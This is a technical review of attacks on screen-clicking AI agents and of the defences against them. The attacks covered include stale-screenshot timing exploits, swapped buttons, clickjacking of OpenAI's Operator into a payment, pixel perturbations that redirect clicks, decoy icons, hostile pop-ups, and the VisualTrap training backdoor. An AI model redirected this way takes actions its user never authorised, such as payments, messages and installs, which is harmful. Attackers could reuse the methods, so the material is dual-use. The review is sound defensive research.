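The recovery rate *r* does not affect the chance of an irreversible error. If one wrong click in ten is irreversible, an agent with 95 per cent accuracy has about a 10 per cent chance of making such an error in 20 steps, and an agent with 99 per cent accuracy has about a 2 per cent chance. An agent that mistakenly presses "Pay all" on its third step may notice, return to the invoice and complete the task correctly, but the other suppliers will already have been paid.

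## When the element clicked is not the element the agent saw

Grounding benchmarks score a click against the screenshot the model was given. In real use, the click lands on the live screen several seconds later, when a different element may be in that position. An agent that correctly locates "Pay invoice" in the screenshot may therefore click "Pay all" instead.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose a company's print service is allowed to read every file on the server. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks its own permission instead of the employee's. Capability systems prevent this by tying a file's name to the permission to use it, so the employee could not name the payroll file without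 already having access to it.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to GUI agents, which hold the user's authority but choose their targets by looking at a picture. In their definition, the model receives a screenshot *s*′ and returns an action:

*a* = *f*(*s*′)

A visual confused deputy event occurs when the model targets one element, *e*_perceived, but the position in *a* belongs to a different element on the real display, *e*_actual. Liu and colleagues list three causes: misjudged positions, altered screenshots, and screens that change before the click. Better grounding removes only the first.

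A permission rule can block a command to delete a file because the command specifies both the operation and the file. But click(450, 320) specifies neither, so a rule that checks only the command must either allow all such clicks or block them all. Blocking a fixed area of the screen doesn't work either, because windows move and pages scroll. Liu and colleagues point out that asking the model to check its own click is circular, because the model would judge from the same picture that misled it.

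### A misread failure rate

Liu and colleagues appear to have misread a benchmark of desktop tasks when they write that 56.7 per cent of agents' actions miss their intended target. The benchmark, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), tested agents that could use both the screen and ready-made software tools. It measured how many tasks the agents completed, how well they chose when to use tools, and how many steps they took. Its main results include no count of missed clicks. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3 per cent of the tasks when it had tools and up to 50 steps, so it failed 56.7 per cent of them.

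The figure is also implausible as a rate of missed clicks. Claude averaged about 20 steps per task. If each step had only a 43.3 per cent chance of success and the agent could not recover from errors, it would complete a 20-step task about once in 19 million attempts (0.433²⁰).

The mistake weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that an attack would go unnoticed because agents click the wrong thing more often than not. Their other evidence is mostly from early 2025, and the best reported accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro has since risen to about 93 per cent. An attack could still pass for an ordinary misclick, but it becomes more suspicious as misclicks become rarer.

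### Swapping two buttons in the screenshot

To show that altered screenshots are dangerous, Liu and colleagues built a dashboard like those security staff use to handle alerts. One button acknowledged an alert and another reset an administrator's credentials. Their program swapped the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot but left the real screen unchanged. A model using this screenshot to acknowledge the alert would give the position of the real reset button.

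The attack requires a compromised runtime, which could press the reset button itself. Swapping the screenshot would help disguise the attack, though, because the screenshot and click in the log would match. An investigator would need a separate copy of the real screen to detect the swap.

In the demonstration, a script rather than a language model clicked where the researchers expected a model to click, and a dialog opened asking for confirmation of the reset. A model probably could not have detected the swap, since both buttons were genuine images from the same program. But the next screenshot would have shown the unexpected dialog, so the attacker would probably have had to alter that screenshot too.

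### The seconds before the click

Even if the runtime has not been compromised, the screen can change between the agent's screenshot and its click, an interval known as the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found a mean gap of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for open-source Android agents. Much of the gap is the model's thinking time, so safety measures that make an agent reason for longer also give an attacker more time.

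Suppose a page changes at random, once a minute on average. The chance that it changes within *t* seconds is

P(change) = 1 − e^(−*t*/60)

If 6.51 seconds pass between the agent's observation and its click, the chance that the page changes in that time is about 10 per cent. Over 20 clicks with the same gap, the chance of at least one change is about 89 per cent. Most of these changes would be harmless because they would affect parts of the page other than the click target.

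Some ordinary changes to the screen redirect clicks. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load late and cover the place where an agent was about to click. On a phone, an incoming call can put the answer button where the agent meant to press "send". An attacker can deliberately time such a change to follow the screenshot.

### Changes made by a web page

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and in five situations on real websites. They assumed an attacker who controls a site the agent visits but has no access to the agent, browser or computer. The page also had to keep working normally for human visitors.

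They divided the changes into three groups:

- **Interface changes** add, move or cover elements. For example, a subscription pop-up appears over the link to an article.
- **Data changes** leave the button in place but alter what pressing it means. In one case, a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, which may spend at most $600, has read it.
- **Expiring state** makes an action invalid after a time limit. A one-time password may run out while the model is still thinking, and the agent may then request new ones indefinitely.

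| Type of change | Cases | Seven agents that click by position | Three agents that act on page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 5 | Failed every case | Failed no case |
| Data | 7 | Failed every case | Failed every case |
| Expiring state | 2 | Failed every case | Failed every case |

The results are this uniform partly because Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap. The results show that the agents had no protection, but not how often such failures happen in normal browsing.

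The cases also differ greatly in seriousness. Buying a ticket above the user's limit costs money, while an expired password only stops the task. In one real-website case, the agent fails if it reports a share price that has since changed, a mistake a person reading the same page could easily make. Data changes also fall outside Liu and colleagues' definition of a visual confused deputy, because the agent presses the button it intended to press.

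### Changes made by another program

Xu assumes an attacker with more access, who already has a program running in the user's desktop session with ordinary user rights. The program could be a malicious application or a compromised browser extension. One second after the screenshot, it opens a new window, raises a hidden window over the button the agent is about to press, or adds a completely transparent layer to a web page.

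The table gives the share of clicks that the attacks redirected, with 45 trials for each model and attack.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3.6-plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New window covering the whole screen | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Transparent layer over the page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

Smaller new windows (a banner in the corner and a dialog in the centre) redirected none of Claude's clicks in 90 trials, although the dialog often stopped the agent from continuing.

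In the hidden-window attack, more accurate grounding made the agent easier to exploit. Xu had placed the window where Claude clicked, which was on the real button. GPT-4o often clicked below the window and Qwen3.6-plus always did, so their errors protected them. Xu expects that an attacker who had studied those models could move the window to catch their clicks too.

On a desktop, a program with the user's rights can usually read and delete the user's files already, so an attacker gains less from the agent than these success rates suggest. The attack matters more on Android, which isolates apps from each other and requires permission for sensitive actions.

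Qian and colleagues gave their attacking app no sensitive permissions. The app displays an ordinary button, waits until the agent has taken its screenshot, and then brings another app to the front, so the agent's tap lands there instead. The attack redirected single taps in every trial on all six agents tested, and the agents sent text messages and installed apps on the attacker's behalf. Each agent carried out at least 10 of the 15 attack tasks. The attacker must know the other app's layout and the agent's usual speed, which Qian and colleagues assume the attacker can learn by testing on a similar phone.

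Tasks with a confirmation dialog were harder for the attacker. The agents refused to confirm a deletion in 59 of 60 trials when the dialog was unrelated to the user's task, but confirmed it in 34 of 60 when the attacking app had first shown a plausible reason for deleting files. Qian and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a rise from 0 to 100 per cent, although only one of the six agents reached 100 per cent.

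### A click on an invisible form

Jones and colleagues tested clickjacking, in which a page lines up a harmless-looking button with a hidden control. They built an imitation blog whose only visible button let the reader enter, and aligned that button with an invisible form from another site that made a simulated payment. They then asked OpenAI's Operator, running in a logged-in browser session, to enter the blog and summarise the latest post.

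Operator clicked the button and submitted the payment without asking the user to confirm. Jones and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since introduced mitigations. This was a single demonstration on a 2025 system, so it doesn't establish a success rate or show how today's agents would behave.

Jones and colleagues blame the failure partly on a time-of-check to time-of-use mismatch, since a page's code can change between the screenshot and the click. But in their description, the invisible form was already on the page when Operator looked at it, so a second screenshot would have looked the same as the first. The more basic problem was that the screenshot did not show what the click would do.

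The case also does not fit any of Liu and colleagues' three causes well, because Operator found the visible button correctly, nobody altered the screenshot, and the screen did not have to change.

### Whether a label helps

If the model answers "2" instead of giving coordinates, the benefit depends on what the application does with the number. For example, if label 2 is the "Pay invoice" button and an advertisement pushes the buttons down before the click, the way the application uses the number determines whether the click still lands on "Pay invoice".

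If the application has already converted the label to the point (620, 420), it clicks the advertisement. If it kept a reference to the live element instead, it can find the button at its new position or report that the button is gone.

Jiang and colleagues' results support this distinction. WebVoyager uses numbered labels but acts on page elements, and it resisted all five interface changes. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed under all five.

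The same weakness appears on Android. AppAgent picks its target from the system's list of on-screen elements, yet the attack redirected its single taps as reliably as those of the other agents, presumably because Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that position when the tap arrives. AppAgent resisted some longer attacks, which relied on tapping a notification that was missing from its list.

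A live reference does not protect against data changes, because the "Buy" button remains the same element when the price goes up. It also may not protect against a transparent layer, which can receive the click if the browser tool looks up the element's current position and sends an ordinary mouse click there. Xu tested only agents that click by coordinates, so the results do not show whether this happens with live references.

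### Checking the screen again

The obvious response to a stale screenshot is to check the screen again just before the click. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a 160-by-160-pixel area around the planned click with the same area in the first screenshot. If their structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images, is below 0.92, it cancels the click.
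2. It compares the rest of the screen, and cancels if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably.
3. It compares the lists of open windows, and cancels if a new window has a title containing a word such as "alert" or "security".

With Claude, the defence stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used new or hidden windows, and it took less than 0.1 seconds per click. The third comparison added nothing in these trials because the first two caught every attack. Against the transparent layer, the defence cancelled only one click in 45, and Xu attributes that cancellation to unrelated movement in the browser.

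Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. With so few trials, the true rate could still be close to 10 per cent. The trials also seem to have used a quiet desktop, where background activity changed less than 0.04 per cent of the screen. A 300-by-250-pixel advertisement covers 3.6 per cent of a 1920-by-1080 screen, or 18 times the threshold, so the second comparison could stop many harmless clicks on a page with a rotating advertisement or a video.

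Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page's code and layout instead of its appearance. While the model is processing, the browser records changes such as added or removed elements, altered text and altered sizes. If it has recorded any change by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this defence to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. None produced a failure, though all had done so without the defence. Simply warning the model in its prompt that pages may change made no measurable difference.

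A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. An attacker who has to pick one moment for the change then has a chance of success of at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With a thinking time of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. The attack succeeded only twice in one set of 1,000 real trials and three times in another. The risk to one user is low, but on a page that thousands of agents visit, the attack could still succeed against a few of them.

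Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, can trigger their defence, but they did not measure how often this happens. If a busy page changes at random every five seconds on average and the gap is 6.51 seconds, the defence would stop about 73 per cent of clicks. They count a cancelled action as a success for the defence, so their results do not show how many tasks the agent could still complete.

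Monitoring a web page cannot detect another program's window on top of the browser, and comparing screenshots cannot detect a change with no visible effect. Monitoring the page's code might catch Xu's transparent layer, and Xu proposes adding such a check. Neither defence would detect an invisible form that was there from the start, because both check only for changes. A compromised runtime could also skip the check or feed it false information.

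Closing the gap completely would require help from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would click only if the condition still held at that moment. They also suggest briefly freezing the part of the page around the target.

### Judging the target and the reason

Checking the screen for changes does not help when the model picks the wrong button on a screen that stays still. Liu and colleagues therefore built a guardrail that runs outside the agent. It uses two classifiers to judge the click itself and can block an action.

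One classifier compares a small image of the area around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The other compares the model's stated reason with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, the guardrail blocks the click if either classifier finds a closer match among the restricted or dangerous examples. Each check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

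In the largest test, the researchers simulated one correct and three wrong clicks on each of 260 ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, for a total of 1,040 cases. The best version of the guardrail caught 87.4 per cent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 per cent of the correct ones, so it missed about 98 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong clicks caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 0.915.

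Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, and the F1 score would be much lower for an agent that made fewer mistakes. If an agent made 1,000 clicks and 50 were wrong, a guardrail with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 44 of the wrong clicks but also block about 106 correct ones. Roughly seven in ten alarms would be false, and F1 would drop to about 0.44. If false alarms were independent, about 91 per cent of 20-click tasks would have at least one.

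In one smaller test, Liu and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use. The guardrail's classifiers blocked all seven harmful clicks, but also two of the six safe ones. The researchers acknowledge that only one of the seven was a real mismatch between the intended button and the one clicked. The guardrail blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

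Another test had 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The image classifier caught none of the ten dangerous clicks, while the text classifier caught all ten. But the danger was explicit in the reasons given for those clicks, for example that the agent was sending stolen keys. An agent that has misread the screen would give an innocent reason, because it does not know that its click will do something other than what it intends.

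Suppose a payment page has two plain grey buttons, "Pay invoice" and "Pay all". The model writes that it is paying the March invoice, but its click lands on "Pay all". The classifier that checks the button and the one that checks the model's stated reason may both allow the click, because both the button and the reason seem harmless. Catching this error would require comparing the name of the button under the click with the one in the model's description.

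The guardrail also needs a trustworthy picture of the screen. If a compromised runtime has already altered the screenshot it receives, the guardrail will inspect the same false button as the model. To detect a swapped button or a late change, the guardrail would have to take its own screenshot just before the click. Liu and colleagues claim only partial protection against altered screenshots.

Each organisation must also maintain its own stored examples, and poorly chosen ones can do harm. When the researchers doubled the number of text examples, the guardrail blocked more safe actions. The guardrail checks one click at a time, so it cannot detect a harmful sequence of individually harmless clicks, and it does not check what the agent types.

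None of these checks can reliably stop an agent from clicking an element that a hostile page has persuaded it to choose. The screen may not have changed, the button may look ordinary, and the agent may honestly describe the action as part of its task.

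## Attacks that make the agent pick the wrong position

An attacker can interfere only with grounding, without changing the agent's plan or the live screen. The planner correctly outputs "click the Pay invoice button", but the locator returns the position of something else. Most of the studies below tested single screenshots, so their success rates are per click.

### Small changes to the pixels

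Thousands of colour changes, each too small for a person to notice, can together greatly alter a vision model's output. In a 2025 robustness study, Zhao and colleagues tested this on three open locators: OS-Atlas-Base-7B, UGround-V1-7B and the older SeeClick. They changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

An untargeted attack only has to make the click miss. The attacker needs the model's vision encoder *f*, the part that converts the image *s* into numbers, and looks for the change *δ* that moves its output furthest from the original:

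maximise ‖*f*(*s* + *δ*) − *f*(*s*)‖², with no value in *δ* larger than 16

A targeted attack must make the agent click where the attacker chooses. The attacker needs the weights of the whole model to adjust the pixels until the model is likely to output particular coordinates.

On ScreenSpot-v2, the untargeted attack reduced OS-Atlas's average accuracy from 82 to about 35 per cent and UGround's from 87 to about 52. Ordinary blur, noise and colour changes lowered accuracy by at most 5.27 per cent. The targeted attack mostly failed. Its target was a patch in the top left corner covering 0.04 per cent of the image, which OS-Atlas picked in 0.4 per cent of cases and UGround in 9.9 per cent.

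Low resolution made both attacks more effective. With images limited to about 200,000 pixels, the equivalent of 448 by 448, the targeted attack's success rate rose to 3.7 per cent for OS-Atlas and 23.3 per cent for UGround. SeeClick, which normally works at that size, clicked the attacker's patch 76.3 per cent of the time. OS-Atlas's accuracy without an attack also fell to 45 per cent, so a developer who shrinks screenshots heavily to save tokens may lose both accuracy and security.

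A wrong first digit in a coordinate moves the click much further than a wrong last digit. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) made the attack much stronger by taking this into account. Its untargeted version calculates the average position implied by the model's digit probabilities and pushes it as far as possible from the correct position.

That average works poorly for a targeted attack. If the attacker wants the digit 5 and the model gives a 48 per cent chance to 1, 16 per cent to 8 and 36 per cent to 9, the average is 5, but the model will write 1. The targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each wanted digit directly, giving most weight to the hundreds digit.

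The table shows success rates on clicks that the models got right before the attack.

| Attack | OS-Atlas (% of clicks) | UGround (% of clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, earlier encoder method | 58.5 | 42.2 |
| Untargeted, MissClick | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| Targeted, earlier coordinate method | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Targeted, MissClick | 44.9 | 62.7 |

The targets here were real elements elsewhere on the same screen, with a median size of 0.8 per cent of the image. This is 20 times the size of the corner patch in the 2025 study, so part of the rise in targeted success since then comes from easier targets. The gain is still large in the table, which compares methods on the same targets. In one example, the attack moved a click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

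However, this attacker needs a lot of access. The attacks in both studies alter the whole screenshot, which a compromised runtime could do, but such a runtime could also simply swap two buttons. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which developers of commercial models keep private. When the image was prepared on one open model and used on the other, targeted attacks succeeded only 3.4 or 8.7 per cent of the time, depending on which model was used to prepare it. Untargeted attacks succeeded 17.0 or 38.6 per cent of the time, so an attacker without the right weights is more likely to cause a miss than to choose where the click goes.

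Ran and Zhao also tested two simple defences, compressing the screenshot as a JPEG and blurring it. These cut the success rate of targeted attacks to below 5 per cent and of untargeted attacks to between 13 and 21 per cent, but lowered normal accuracy by up to 4.95 points. The attacker in this test did not account for the defences. An attacker who accounted for the compression when choosing the pixel changes would probably do better, so the figures are a best case for the defence. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences.

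Numbered labels would stop these particular attacks because the model would not write coordinates. An attacker could instead make the model write the number of the wrong button, which might be easier because only one digit has to change. These are inferences, since neither study attacked a model that used labels.

### Advertisements that attract clicks

In *Magnetic Ads*, a University of Washington course project, Navot tested whether an advertiser who controls only one rectangle on a page can divert an agent's click to it.

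The first version was a crude advertisement with fake page controls. Navot asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model, where to click to get a deal. Each model gave a point inside the advertisement on all three tries. Navot needed fewer than five queries per model to find an advertisement that worked.

Three tries are too few to estimate a success rate. An attack that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The question was also vague, and an advertisement offering a deal is arguably a reasonable answer to it. A more specific request from the planner, such as "the Add to cart button below the product's price", would give the locator more information.

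The second version looked like a normal advertisement but contained pixel changes that were hard or impossible to see. It made a detection model report that the page's search bar and purchase buttons were inside the advertisement. But the detector was YOLOv8 Nano, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and Navot had trained it on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. The attack used the detector's weights, and it stopped working when the screen resolution or the image processing changed slightly.

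Navot expects the method to carry over to large grounding models but did not test this. Navot also saw an altered advertisement work on other pages and in other positions, but did not measure how often. The project therefore shows that the attack is possible against a small detector, but gives little idea of the danger to the agents people use. Navot did not test any defences.

Whether numbered labels would help depends on how the application finds the elements to label. If it takes them from the DOM, a fake button inside an image is not a separate element and gets no number of its own, although the whole advertisement usually does. If it detects them from the pixels, as OmniParser does, the invisible attack targets that detector and, if successful, could give the fake button its own number. Navot tested neither arrangement.

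### Harmless-looking elements added to the screen

In *Magnetic Ads*, the invisible version of the attack needed the model's weights, and the imitation controls looked suspicious to people. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by adding ordinary icons from real interfaces to screenshots. The icons contain no instruction, so a filter that looks for hostile text would not detect them.

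The attack is a search:

1. A language model receives the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct element. It proposes an icon to add and a place to put it.
2. A program fetches the closest match from a large collection of interface elements and pastes it in. It rejects an icon that covers too much of the correct element or looks too much like it.
3. The model under attack receives the edited screenshot and clicks.
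4. If the click is still correct, the search continues from the most promising screenshot so far, and the added icons stay in place.

The search runs for up to five rounds of three attempts each. An attack counts as successful if any attempt makes the click miss the correct element. The researchers prepared one set of icons against UI-TARS-1.5-7B and another against GUI-Owl-7B, then tried both sets on five models. They counted only screenshots that the model had handled correctly before the attack.

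| Model under attack | Random icons (%) | Icons prepared against UI-TARS (%) | Icons prepared against GUI-Owl (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.4 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 | 31.7 | 32.9 |

The largest gain over random icons was 4.4-fold, for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. In the random condition, both the icons and their positions were random, and failed attempts were not used to improve later ones, so better placement alone does not account for the gain. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B figures are based on only about 100 of the 885 screenshots, because the model got the others wrong even without an attack.

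Later tests added 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random icons misled Claude in about 3.2 per cent of cases and guided ones in about 22 per cent, up to 6.9 times as often.

Allowing 15 attempts overstates the threat from an attacker who gets only one. Icons prepared against UI-TARS-1.5-7B fooled that model in only 6.2 per cent of cases with a single attempt. An attacker can test icons on an open model beforehand, but the live page may differ from the test page.

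**Why the icons transfer.** UI-TARS was slightly more vulnerable to the icons prepared against GUI-Owl than to those prepared against UI-TARS itself, which suggests that the searches were not just finding weaknesses peculiar to one model. Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that the icons transfer because many models handle the same ambiguity in interfaces badly, where a plausible icon in a plausible place competes with the correct one.

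The two sets of icons may also have worked equally well because they were similar. The same language model proposed both, with the same guidance and the same collection to draw on. Both explanations could be true, and under either one an attacker would not need access to the exact model. The paper's text gives the difference between the two sets as under one percentage point, but its tables show differences of up to 2 points among the first five models and 4 points for one of the later ones.

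Control over where the click lands transfers much less well between models. After the first success on each screenshot, the researchers continued the search and counted how often later clicks hit an added icon. UI-TARS clicked one in 22.7 per cent of attempts when the icons had been prepared against it, but in only 2.8 per cent when they had been prepared against GUI-Owl. For GUI-Owl, the rates were 16.0 per cent with its own icons and 2.0 per cent with those prepared against UI-TARS. With random icons, the rate was below 1 per cent for both models. Access to the model therefore helps an attacker considerably in making the agent press a particular button, but it isn't needed just to make the task fail.

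Better agents were not reliably harder to mislead. Among the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, the attack's success rate fell from about 38 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 25 per cent at 32 billion. But for OpenCUA, which specialises in operating computers, the rate rose from about 52 per cent at 7 billion to 58 per cent at 32 billion. EvoCUA-32B, the highest-ranked open agent on OSWorld at the time, picked the wrong position in about 38 per cent of cases. Skill at finishing tasks and resistance to misleading icons seem to be partly separate.

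The researchers edited image files, so they did not show how an attacker would get the icons onto someone else's page. A site's owner, a malicious browser extension or another program that draws over the screen could add them. An advertiser could place them only inside the rented ad space, which may be far from the correct button. As defences, Yang, Jin and colleagues suggest checking that different kinds of information about the screen agree and verifying which region the model attended to, but they tested neither.

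The study included no agents that used numbered labels, but labels would probably do little to prevent this attack. An icon that the attacker adds as a real page element also gets a number, and so does a pasted picture if a detector finds the elements. The text list that accompanies the labels might help more than the numbers, because it could show which of two neighbouring icons is named "Pay invoice". On a hostile site, however, the attacker also writes the names.

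### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called a trigger, appears. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model's grounding by altering some of the training examples. In each altered example, they added a small patch of visual noise to the screenshot, left the element's description unchanged, and replaced the element's position with that of the patch. The model learned to locate elements normally on clean screens and to click the patch whenever one was present, regardless of the description.

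By default, the researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the training examples. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the trigger's position on 94.8 per cent of ScreenSpot screens that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on clean screens was 78.7 per cent, compared with 79.0 for a model trained without poison, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. When the poisoned training changed only the vision part of the model, the attack succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time with 5 per cent of the examples poisoned. The trigger could be too faint for a person to see.

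Poisoning five per cent of a dataset the size of UGround's, which has 10 million elements, would take 500,000 examples, and it would be hard to add that many unnoticed. An attacker could more easily train a poisoned model and publish it for others to build on, which Ye and colleagues also consider. The attacker would then have to place the trigger where the agent would see it, for example in a product photo, a profile picture or a video thumbnail.

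The backdoor also survived further training. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean examples of phone and web tasks, as a developer would when building an agent. The 7-billion-parameter agent still acted on the trigger in 86 to 91 per cent of phone tests and 97 to 98 per cent of web tests. In one case, the agent ignored a cookie notice until the researchers put a trigger on its "Accept All" button, and then it clicked the button. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This may have helped the backdoor persist.

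A separate planner did not prevent the attack. With GPT-4o planning and the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model locating elements on the screen, the attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of web tests and 41.6 per cent of desktop tests. Ye and colleagues suspect that the desktop rate was lower because the desktop screenshots had a much higher resolution than the training images. Shrinking a large screenshot changes the patch, so the model may no longer recognise it.

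The only defence they tested was extra training on clean grounding data. When the backdoor was only in the language part of the model, clean data equal to 30 per cent of the original training data cut attack success from 80 to 40 per cent. When it was in the vision part, even 50 per cent had little effect. They also propose filtering suspicious patches out of screenshots and monitoring agents for unexpected clicks, but note that a trigger could be an ordinary icon and that monitoring a long task would take a lot of resources.

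Checking the training data might work better, at least for developers who train their own locator. Every poisoned example pairs a description with the wrong position, so a trusted locator could flag many of them. For an agent already in use, comparing the planner's description with the name of the clicked element would also expose many redirected clicks. Ye and colleagues did not test either check.

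If the locator had to choose a numbered label, a backdoor that had taught it only to output the trigger's coordinates could no longer send a click to an arbitrary point. A trigger on an empty part of the page would have no label to choose. But product photos and thumbnails are often links with their own labels, and an attacker could poison the training data with examples that teach the model to answer with the number of the label on the trigger. VisualTrap did not test this, so it is unknown whether such a backdoor would be as reliable as one that outputs coordinates.

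## Numbered labels and hostile pop-ups

A hostile pop-up contains a visible request to click on it, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks. The attacker doesn't need to alter pixels or poison training data. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested the same kinds of pop-up on agents with and without numbered labels. Labels made little difference when the pop-up included its position on the screen. When it didn't, GPT-4-Turbo clicked on it in 72.8 per cent of steps with labels and 11.3 per cent without them.

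### The pop-up study

The study used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, with five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On both benchmarks, the researchers tested agents that received labelled screenshots and text from the accessibility tree. On OSWorld, they also tested agents that received plain screenshots.

Each pop-up had a short phrase to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click, and a banner that looked like an "OK" button. For agents that used numbered labels, it also had a text description, which appeared in the list of elements. In the default attack, the instruction gave the pop-up's position and the phrase summarised the user's request, so the attacker had to know what the user had asked for.

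A pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had room for one. The attack success rate is the share of those steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up. The software ignored these clicks and let the agent continue, so the study measured clicks but not any harm that might follow.

| Model | OSWorld, plain screenshots (% of steps) | OSWorld, labels (% of steps) | VisualWebArena, labels (% of steps) |
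|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.3 | 91.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 91.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 80.0 | 88.7 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 95.3 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 76.8 |

On OSWorld, numbered labels lowered attack success by 1 to 5 percentage points for four models but raised it by almost 9 for Gemini. Under attack, no agent completed more than 10 per cent of the OSWorld tasks. On VisualWebArena, the agents still completed 43 to 49 per cent, probably because over half of those tasks take five steps or fewer.

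The pop-ups succeeded mainly because of their wording. Agents clicked on blank pop-ups in less than 4 per cent of steps, and halving the size of the normal ones lowered attack success by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

### When the pop-up gives no position

The researchers then varied one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4-Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. One version included an instruction to click but no location. The attack success rate fell from 93.3 to 11.3 per cent against the screenshot agent, but only from 91.8 to 72.8 per cent against the labelled agent.

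The labelling software numbered the pop-up like any other element, so the model only had to read that number. The screenshot agent had to work out the coordinates itself, and GPT-4-Turbo was bad at this.

The same weakness made the screenshot agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 18 per cent of the tasks, compared with 52 per cent for the labelled agent. Labels helped the model reach both the elements the user needed and the one the attacker had added.

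The screenshot agent's resistance was thus a side effect of poor clicking, and a model that gives accurate coordinates should lose it.

Pop-ups with instructions to click a random position or label number attracted few clicks themselves, between 4 and 14 per cent. But on VisualWebArena they reduced task success the most, cutting GPT-4o's success rate from 63.9 to 34.7 per cent. Every number belonged to a working element, so an agent that followed the instruction activated that element and then had to get back to its task.

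### When the attacker does not know the request

When the pop-up showed a fake virus warning in place of the user's request, the labelled agent clicked on it in 58.3 per cent of steps, compared with 90.0 per cent for the screenshot agent. On VisualWebArena, the labelled agent clicked on it in only 1.1 per cent of steps.

Zhang, Yu and Yang think this is because labelled agents also read the warning in the pop-up's text description, where safety training on text could take effect. The screenshot agent tended to treat the warning as a problem to deal with before starting the task. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the description from the virus pop-up.

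The researchers also had a language model guess the user's request from what was on the screen. The screenshot agent clicked pop-ups based on these guesses in 53.9 per cent of steps. The agents using numbered labels clicked them in 34.4 per cent of steps on OSWorld and 8.0 per cent on VisualWebArena.

Labels therefore helped an attacker who did not know the pop-up's position but hindered one who did not know the user's request. Many advertisers would know neither, but the study did not test that case.

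### The numbers or the text

Some of the effect credited to labels came from the text that accompanied them. When the researchers left the pop-up's description empty, the attack's success rate against the labelled agent fell from 91.8 to 68.1 per cent on OSWorld and from 62.1 to 42.9 per cent on VisualWebArena, so most of its success did not depend on the description.

The 68.1 per cent is also well below the screenshot agent's 93.3 per cent for a pop-up with the same visible wording and position. In that comparison, the numbered labels did not by themselves make the agent easier to attack. The list of genuine elements may have given the agent better alternatives to the pop-up.

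This does not show how much the numbers contributed to the 72.8 per cent result, because that pop-up also had a description. Separating their effects would require a pop-up with a number but no position or description, which was not tested.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the pop-ups' text affected their behaviour. The researchers read the reasoning behind 50 successful attacks on each type of OSWorld agent. Agents given numbered labels mentioned the summary of the user's request in 62 per cent of cases and the "OK" banner in 6 per cent. Screenshot agents mentioned the summary in 2 per cent and the banner in 52 per cent.

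An advertising notice also had less effect on labelled agents. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" lowered attack success by 26.8 points for the screenshot agent and 13.9 points for the labelled agent. Removing the advertiser's text description worked better than adding the notice to it, which left attack success at 77.1 per cent.

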